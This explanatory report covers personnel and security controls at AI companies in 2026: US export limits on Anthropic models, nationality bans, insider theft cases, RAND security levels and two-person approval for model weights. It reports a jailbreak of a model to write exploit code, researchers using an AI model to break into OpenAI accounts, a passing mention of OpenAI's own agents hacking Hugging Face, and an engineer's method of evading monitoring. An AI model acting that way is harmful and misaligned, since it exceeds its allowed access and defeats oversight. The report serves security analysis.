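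The administration also had good reason to examine the payment systems. The inspector general found that in two months the bureau had made more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, with invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits. Many of the payments may have been legitimate, and 98 per cent came from the tax service, but nobody could check whether the recipients owed the government money. The bureau had also not checked its international payments against its list of debtors since that system began in 2004.

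Critics reply that the president must obey the law too. Congress decides how to spend public money, and Vargas noted that the executive cannot withhold that money merely because it prefers a different policy. A career official with job security can refuse an unlawful order without losing a salary. Critics also value continuity, and the studies of Brazilian schools and American post offices support them, though neither involved a system as complex as a national payment system.

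The two sides disagree most about an official like Lebryk. If the press reports are right, he and his superiors could have disagreed about whether his resistance was obstruction or obedience to the law. Under the older rules, an official dismissed for such a refusal could ask an outside board to settle that question. Someone in a Schedule Policy/Career post would lose the right to that appeal, so in most cases the agency would review its own decision.

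The president could set policy without giving Elez an account. Bureau staff had first searched for the foreign aid files by hand, and the State Department stopped one file by asking the bureau not to pay it. An engineer might still need access to improve the software, and Vargas's conditions allowed for that. Wunderly met them about nine weeks after the first court order, and Trump had planned for the programme to last 18 months.

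## Nationality limits on AI staff in the United States and China

A private company in the United States normally decides who uses its computers, but export law lets the government restrict use by foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers, and it lasted 18 days. Some members of Congress want a longer-lasting ban on Chinese citizens in the government's research laboratories. China has reportedly restricted foreign travel by its own AI specialists.

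### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners, who used it to defend software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer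 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that night, including Americans, whom the rule on foreigners did not restrict. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address shows where a customer lives but not their nationality, and a business account may serve employees of many nationalities. Some requests come from automated tools acting for people unknown to the AI company. A law firm warned business customers in a note on Mondaq that they might themselves be making an export if their foreign employees reached the models through such a tool.

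### What counts as an export

US law treats any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law counts it as an export to China. Green card holders are not foreign persons under this rule, so it covers a Canadian on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card.

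The Commerce Department normally controls technology by putting it on a list. Model weights are not on the list, because in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a rule that would have added them. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation he cited covers military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality.

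It is also unclear whether using a model counts as a release of technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could still argue that a rival can train an imitation on a huge number of answers, a practice called distillation. But Commerce does not consider it a deemed export to give a foreign person in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

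The government has a much stronger case when an employee works directly with the weights, which probably does involve a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. Its legal argument was therefore strongest for a fairly small group of researchers and administrators and weakest for the public. An order limited to those employees would also have been easy to obey, because employers must check their employees' right to work and so already know their status.

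Whether a foreign administrator's access requires a deemed-export licence can depend on who employs them. In 2011 the US Commerce Department advised that cloud providers don't need these licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. If that advice applies to rented training clusters, the cloud provider might not need a licence for a foreign administrator, while the AI company renting the cluster would need one for an administrator with the same access.

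On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the order's legal basis and the technical evaluations behind it, and asked whether other models had the same capability (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A software company sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the order before any court had ruled on it.

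### The government's reasons

An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest early explanation. The official said another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

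Anthropic confirmed part of this, saying that the report came from researchers at Amazon and concerned Fable 5. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. All the older and weaker models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If that result is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability that China already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

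Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was the job of another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require such a review. His testimony is on the record, unlike the remarks to Axios, but the evidence for the decision remains almost as unclear.

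### What the foreign employees lost

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered its foreign employees but does not say how many there were. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) says that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. They kept their jobs and could use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, but those who had helped build the new ones could not legally use them without a licence. Neither of Anthropic's statements says whether foreign researchers also had to stop working with the weights or the training code.

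Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. A second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, dropped the licence requirement for them and for approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards that Anthropic had made for the public, stayed in place for another four days.

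Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his letter, which says Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless requests more often.

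None of the published terms concerned the nationality or vetting of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick wanted changes to the product and its release, and the deemed-export rule let him stop the company until he got them. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Foreign employees at other companies could therefore lose access over a dispute unrelated to them.

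### Proposals for a lasting bar

Officials had reportedly considered a broader ban before the Anthropic order. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* cites one person with knowledge of the early discussions, who said someone had suggested banning foreign nationals from working on the most advanced models. The ban would have been part of the executive order on AI that Trump signed in June, but it was never included in a draft. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, cites a news report that officials dropped the idea after AI companies objected. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the administration has not confirmed either.

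In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the US energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals from every national laboratory site and from all the laboratories' information and technology. The Energy Department owns 17 of these laboratories, which have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and is using them for the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up research with AI. According to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), the department approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents.

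Congress had already passed a narrower ban, which keeps citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories starting 15 April 2025 (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). The GATE Act would extend this ban to all 17 national laboratories and add Cuba to the list. Under the House version, people who already have access would lose it (Washington Free Beacon, 2026, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*). The energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days.

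A follow-up letter lists about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). Adding these up could count some people twice, and the letter does not say how many worked on AI or anything secret.

### The case for exclusion

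The eleven senators give three reasons why vetting is not enough. So many Chinese nationals apply that the department's counterintelligence office cannot keep up. China also hides people's ties to the Communist Party, so a check may find nothing. And a scientist with no such ties may come under pressure later.

The third reason, that Chinese officials can pressure citizens abroad, is the hardest to answer. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. The law doesn't explicitly mention citizens living abroad, although Lee and Cotton write that it binds them wherever they live. Even without legal action, officials can intimidate someone whose parents live in China. Vetting can identify these family ties but can't establish whether the employee would give in to pressure.

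Paul Dabbar, who supervised most of the laboratories in Trump's first term, argued for a ban with waivers at the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). He said he had found laboratory employees who were also working for China, in one case on nuclear weapons. He had moved approvals up to his own level, but believed that officials had since passed many back down to the laboratories. A default ban would force a senior official to justify each exception. Supporters can also point to the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit China.

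However, nationality is a crude test for spies. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude honest colleagues as well as spies, and it would miss spies of other nationalities. Julius Rosenberg, Aldrich Ames and Edward Snowden were Americans. Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany but became a British citizen before he went to Los Alamos, so a ban on citizens of enemy countries would not have excluded him. Geraldine Richmond, who held the equivalent post under Biden, told the same hearing that she had received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work, which she believed was an attempt to recruit her.

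Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, accepted much of Dabbar's account of the threat. She said existing protections were designed to catch intelligence officers, whereas China also collects technology through students, scientists and business people. But she thought "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only help China. She proposed faster approval for visiting researchers who accept clear rules.

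### How much the companies depend on foreign researchers

About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Khawam and Schnabel cite. They also cite the MacroPolo talent tracker's finding that 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Richmond told the Senate that 60 per cent of people with doctorates working in computer science and mathematics in the United States were born abroad.

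None of these figures measures how many people a ban would remove. A researcher born in Beijing may now be an American citizen, and an American who studied at Oxford counts as educated abroad. The AI companies do not publish their staff's citizenship. The share of foreign persons is surely below 70 per cent, but it could still be large enough that a ban would cripple some teams.

The June order is weak evidence of the harm a permanent ban would do, because it lasted less than three weeks and left older models available. A permanent ban would also affect people who had not yet applied. Khawam and Schnabel write that China is the main alternative destination for these researchers and actively recruits them. Some of the researchers American companies turned away would probably end up building models for China, the country the ban was meant to hold back.

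### Technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel would keep foreign staff but limit what each person can access. Chip makers, aerospace companies and universities already do this through technology control plans, written procedures that state who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

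AI companies would have to adapt these plans, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive an answer that is itself controlled. A record of opened files would not show this, so Khawam and Schnabel recommend logging staff prompts and the model's responses.

They would match the vetting to the damage a person could do.

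| What the person can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or hacking | A review of travel, contacts and business ties with certain countries |
| Move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, an assessment like that for a government clearance, and continuous checks |

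The middle level comes from the rules on military exports. Under these rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled information, but employers are expected to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular visits to China. This is fairer than judging people by nationality alone, but a Chinese engineer who visits her parents in China every year will still attract more suspicion than one who has cut off her family.

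Vetting would not remove the need for licences. Some exceptions let companies share technology with nationals of partner countries, but there is no similar exception for Chinese nationals. A company must apply separately for each employee, who cannot do the controlled work while waiting. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies to exclude them from some weapons-related tests, though not from the models in general.

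### What employment and privacy law allow

Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, which limits secret investigations of employees. An employer there that orders an investigative report from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment, which would show a spy what the investigators had missed.

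Federal law also generally bars employers from rejecting a worker because of national origin, and from preferring citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules rarely require such a preference, because they do not treat permanent residents and refugees as foreign persons. In 2023 General Motors settled a Justice Department case over how it had combined export-control checks with checks on the right to work. An AI company that refused to hire anyone born in China would therefore face serious legal risk, even if it called the policy a security measure.

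Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the California rules. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, as part of the vetting help offered in a June 2026 presidential memorandum. Or Congress could override the state's disclosure requirements for a few sensitive jobs.

Both would protect the investigators' methods but would also make it harder for an innocent person to answer a false claim. Employees accused under the 1947 loyalty order had the same problem. An independent reviewer with access to the file could reduce the danger, as could a rule that a doubtful result leads to narrower access rather than dismissal.

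### Passports and travel in China

China, by contrast, worries that its own AI specialists will take their knowledge abroad. Most of what outsiders know about its travel limits comes from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as Beijing believes happened when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou of Huawei at American request in 2018. According to the report, those who travelled had to describe their plans beforehand and report to the authorities on their return.

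The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had been told to hand in their passports. A year later, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to the American company Meta. The Chinese government had confirmed the review in January 2026, but the report of the travel ban relied on unnamed sources.

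China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security or interests. Many state employees have long had to hand their passports to their employers. The reports about DeepSeek and Manus are notable because these are private companies, but the reports don't establish how many AI workers face travel limits or whether there is a national policy.

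Keeping an employee's passport makes it harder for a rival to hire them or for a foreign intelligence service to meet them in person, but it does not stop an administrator from copying weights over a network. It may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning to China, since they might not be able to leave again. An American ban on hiring Chinese nationals would work in China's favour, because researchers who could not get a job in California would have less to lose by going back.

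### Party appointments in telecoms and power

The Communist Party officially controls who runs China's largest state companies. Its Organisation Department, which manages senior personnel, oversees appointments to the top posts at the main telecom and power companies, and the companies announce the results. In November 2004 the party moved the heads of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom into one another's jobs, although the three companies competed for customers and had shareholders in Hong Kong and New York.

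These appointments directly affect AI because China Telecom trains its own large language models and training clusters need electricity. They do not always put loyalty ahead of competence. Shu Yinbiao, who became chairman of State Grid in 2016, had spent his career as a power engineer. Mao Weiming, by contrast, came to the post from a provincial government in January 2020 and left within the year to become governor of Hunan, which gave him little time to learn to run the world's largest electricity company.

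Moving executives between companies prevents any of them from taking sole control of a network, as Terry Childs did in San Francisco. It protects less well against dishonesty. Chang Xiaobing ran China Unicom for more than a decade after the 2004 reshuffle, and the party then put him in charge of China Telecom in 2015. Investigators detained him within months, and a court later imprisoned him for taking bribes.

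The party has no comparable formal power to choose the head of a private company such as DeepSeek, which its founder controls. That may be one reason the authorities would use passport controls, which give them power over people they did not appoint.

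## How AI companies restrict their own staff

American AI companies protect their secrets mainly by limiting what each employee can see and copy at work, because they cannot keep employees' passports. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets after he took documents about how to build a training cluster. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer who they say used a hidden recorder in meetings. Neither case appears to involve model weights, which companies guard more closely than documents and conversations. The companies' strictest controls would therefore have done little to stop either man.

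### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Together they explained much of how to build and run a large training cluster.

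While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and was its chief executive. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and prosecutors presented evidence that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

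Ding's job gave him access to much of this material. The original indictment, from March 2024, says he got around Google's monitoring by pasting text from company files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. It also says that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the entry records showed him at work.

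Google caught one later upload. According to the indictment, an investigator questioned Ding in December 2023, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google had not yet found the earlier uploads. Ding copied the stolen pages to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before he resigned. Until then, they had been in an account on Google's cloud service for at least seven months, where the company might have been able to freeze them.

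Searching all of Ding's uploads when the first alarm went off would probably have helped more than stricter hiring. Google hired him in 2019, and no background check then could have found a company he founded in 2023. An alarm for unusually large transfers would probably have missed him too, because he took an average of only about six pages a day. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him either. Two thousand pages might take up 100 megabytes, which a cap of one megabyte a second would let through in less than two minutes. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have been more useful, though he could still have photographed the screen.

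### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and held encrypted contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September. The company fired Alfozan on 9 October, and federal agents arrested him the same day.

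The recorder in OpenAI's conference room was built from a part that sells for $24 on Amazon, though OpenAI called the device sophisticated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint says someone used a chatbot account linked to the wife of Alfozan, the accused man, to ask how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. OpenAI installed one afterwards, and prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television.

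Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Some had AI-written transcripts, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one of a meeting with a foreign government. If the recorder was placed on about 28 September, most of the September recordings must have come from another device or an earlier placement.

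### What prosecutors have and have not charged

Alfozan faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that the defendant had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 24 November one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, Alex Tse, said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered the defendant released on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The next day the government asked the court to revoke the release, according to KQED's *Federal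 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

The government suspects him largely because of his contacts. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. Antena 3 reported that he was also in touch with the Saudi communications minister. When he was arrested, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. They also say he had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. An engineer who hoped to work in Saudi Arabia could have had these contacts without being a spy. The recordings are harder to explain innocently, but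 prosecutors have said he may have wanted them to advance his own business prospects.

Nationality rules like the order Anthropic received in June 2026 would not have kept Alfozan out, because he has been a permanent resident since 2020, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. An investigator could easily have found his Saudi business ties, since he listed a post at a Riyadh investment firm on his LinkedIn profile, but many honest engineers have similar ties.

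OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the conference room, which only executives and their assistants could book, but a booking system does not physically keep people out. A lock that opened only for people on the meeting list, or a camera in the room from the start, might have stopped him. Weekly searches might also have found a recorder sooner than the routine check that found one.

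The other weak point was OpenAI's internal search. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an employee AI tool to look for information about executives' meetings with Saudi officials. Such a tool can undo a need-to-know limit, because it gathers details from messages and documents that an employee would otherwise have to find one by one. Limiting its answers to files that the employee needs for work makes it much less useful to a spy, but also to an engineer trying to learn what another team has done.

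### How the companies protect their secrets

Anthropic has been the most specific about access to weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which it published in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, describes more than 100 security measures, including requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and allowing only approved software on work computers. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. These are the company's own claims, and it did not say in the announcement how many employees could still access the weights.

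OpenAI is better known for separating its projects from each other. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of imitating its models. It had put some projects in "tents", so that only employees cleared for a project could discuss it. It also kept some of its technology on offline computers, blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them, and scanned fingerprints at some doors. By November 2026 it had added turnstiles and walled-off areas to its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

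Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, using a scale from RAND. The Ding case is better evidence of how Google's monitoring works in practice, but it concerns events in 2022 and 2023, and Google may have changed its controls since. Meta goes further in physically separating staff. Constantin reports that other employees cannot enter its Superintelligence Lab's building, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

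OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also train their staff to resist approaches from outsiders. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint describes one scenario from OpenAI's training, in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners have been compromised. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings. This training may help employees recognise a stranger's approach, but it does little against a colleague who already has a reason to be in the building.

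### Warnings from former OpenAI employees

In November 2026, a Reuters report carried by NDTV described years of internal complaints about security at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had warned leaders and the board, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. One complaint concerned the main code repository, which held most of the company's code and let anyone with access see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service.

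The report does not necessarily contradict the 2025 restrictions. OpenAI could put its most secret projects in tents while leaving most of its code open to engineers, and one of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three of the sources said it had not done so before.

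The reply leaves much useful information accessible to ordinary staff. Ding's case shows that plans for a cluster can be worth stealing even without a model. The main repository's size and confusing contents used to give it some protection, because a thief might not know what to take. AI agents have weakened that protection because they can search the code quickly.

The security company Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems that included the main repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access, so letting more employees open a file gives hackers more accounts through which to reach it.

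The former employees' complaints are limited evidence because their names are not public, some of their information may be out of date, and people who left over a disagreement may remember the company's failings best. But Hacktron's account supports their main point, and OpenAI did not deny that the main repository is widely accessible. According to one source, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, which suggests it did not think its existing protection was good enough.

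### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop, and the table lists those attackers. The last column is partly inferred from them, and the level 5 entry draws on the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What this requires of personnel controls |
|---|---|---|
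| 1 | An amateur | Individual accounts and basic care with passwords |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | Security training and prompt removal of old accounts |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | A programme to detect insiders, and far fewer people with access to weights |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | Protection against employees whom a foreign service has planted, bribed or threatened |
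| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | Repeated screening, escorts, and no sensitive action by one person alone |

The biggest change for staff comes at level 3, where a company can no longer assume that everyone with a valid account is honest. Levels 4 and 5 are harder to reach because a state can spend years placing someone in a job. RAND expected companies to need help from government security agencies to reach level 5.

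RAND did not grade individual companies, and the intrusions of 2026 give only a rough idea of how secure they are. Hacktron's team had three people, far fewer than a state could use. In October another security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data consisted of some business contacts and basic account records. RAND's levels measure how well a company protects its model weights, and neither start-up is known to have reached any. A company could protect its weights well but its messages poorly. Still, a company that three researchers can break into is unlikely to be able to keep a determined state out of all its other data.

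### The insiders a company does not promise to stop

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the company's third security standard did not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request more access to them. It also did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, including through its employees. The standard is therefore weaker on insiders than RAND's level 3, despite the similar number.

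The exclusion covers many of the people best placed to steal a model, including cluster administrators and many researchers. The standard still applies to employees who would first have to break into the relevant systems, such as sales staff. Anthropic could defend the exclusion by arguing that the standard was meant to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. A company with thousands of employees may also be unable to promise that none of its trusted administrators will betray it. But customers who read only that Anthropic protects its models from insiders might assume that this includes protection from administrators.

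Google's framework has a similar but less obvious gap. It recommends RAND's level 2 for some dangerous abilities, including certain kinds of help with weapons, but RAND doesn't count insiders among the attackers until level 3. Google recommends level 3 or 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI says its security programme is designed to protect against insiders, criminals and states. This claim is broader than Anthropic's but harder to test, because OpenAI doesn't say which insiders it expects to stop.

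### Hiring people to catch spies

The companies have recruited from the intelligence services to deal with these threats. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Anthropic has also recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its employees.

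Most counter-intelligence jobs at technology companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Anthropic describes one reason for the demand in its stock-market filing. It says people have applied for jobs under false identities, and warns that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. A former intelligence officer may recognise such pressure sooner than an engineer. But the officer may be no better at judging whether a download of model files is normal, and needs technical staff to explain it.

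These new staff have little power over executives. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" over what executives do. If the security chief reports to the chief executive, an investigator who suspects the chief executive of wrongdoing has no obvious place to report it except the board.

### The price in speed and openness

Strict controls take much less staff time when they cover few actions. Suppose a company receives 40 requests a day to use its weights directly, and a second engineer spends 15 minutes checking each one. The checks take 10 hours a day, a little more than one full-time job. If new barriers around ordinary code delay each of 2,000 engineers by 15 minutes a day, the company loses 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time jobs. These numbers are invented, but a difference of this kind helps explain why a company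 might require two people to approve access to weights and still let most engineers read most of its code.

Time is especially valuable to companies in close competition. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His view is plausible because a delay hurts the company immediately, while a theft may stay hidden for years and do much of its harm to other people. OpenAI's transfer of engineers in August shows that leaders will sometimes give up speed for security, but it came only after the company's own agents had hacked Hugging Face and Hacktron's researchers had broken in.

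The value of openness is harder to measure. Many AI researchers came from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and companies use a similar culture to attract them. A researcher in one compartment may spend weeks on a problem that someone in another has already solved. Strict compartments could also have kept the organisations running Lablup's cluster from pooling the records that showed why their data loaded slowly. But most colleagues can help with a problem without seeing everything about a model, and few need to know which ministers the executives are meeting.

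## Applying personnel controls to a frontier training cluster

Suppose 60 administrators run a frontier training cluster and three of them are compromised. One works for a foreign intelligence service, another is being blackmailed, and the third plans to sell the weights. The company has already vetted everyone, and because spies are rare, another round of tests would mostly flag honest people. The numbers are invented, and three in 60 is probably far too many for a well-run company, but the example illustrates how much a second approver helps and how easily a company can lose that benefit.

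### Sixty administrators, three of them compromised

Suppose three of a cluster's 60 administrators are compromised. If any administrator can copy the weights alone, there is a 5 per cent chance that the person on duty is compromised. If copying needs two administrators, whom the system picks at random, the chance that both are compromised is 0.17 per cent, because only three of the 1,770 possible pairs consist of two compromised people.

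| People who must approve | All of them compromised | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.17% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 14.5% |

The last column matters because anyone whose approval is needed can also block the action. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft about 30 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a compromised person can obstruct the work. That is worth accepting for copying or altering the weights, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. But one person should usually be able to stop a training run alone, because the run can resume from its last checkpoint.

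The 0.17 per cent chance applies to a single action. If the company handles 40 sensitive requests a day and draws a new pair for each, a pair in which both people are compromised will come up about once every 15 days. With permanent pairs, there is a 95 per cent chance that no two of the three compromised people are partners, but a 5 per cent chance that two of them are and can act every day. NIST's advice to rotate pairs still makes sense, but rotation gives patient insiders more chances to act if they know about each other, which they may not if they work for different outside groups.

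The benefit disappears if insiders can choose their partners, because a compromised administrator will pick another compromised administrator and the risk returns to 5 per cent. A company can allow this by accident if it lets administrators cancel a request and draw a new partner. Each draw has a 3.4 per cent chance of producing one of the other two compromised people, so the chance is about 50 per cent after 20 draws. The system should therefore keep the same partner when someone resubmits a request, and security staff should investigate repeated cancellations.

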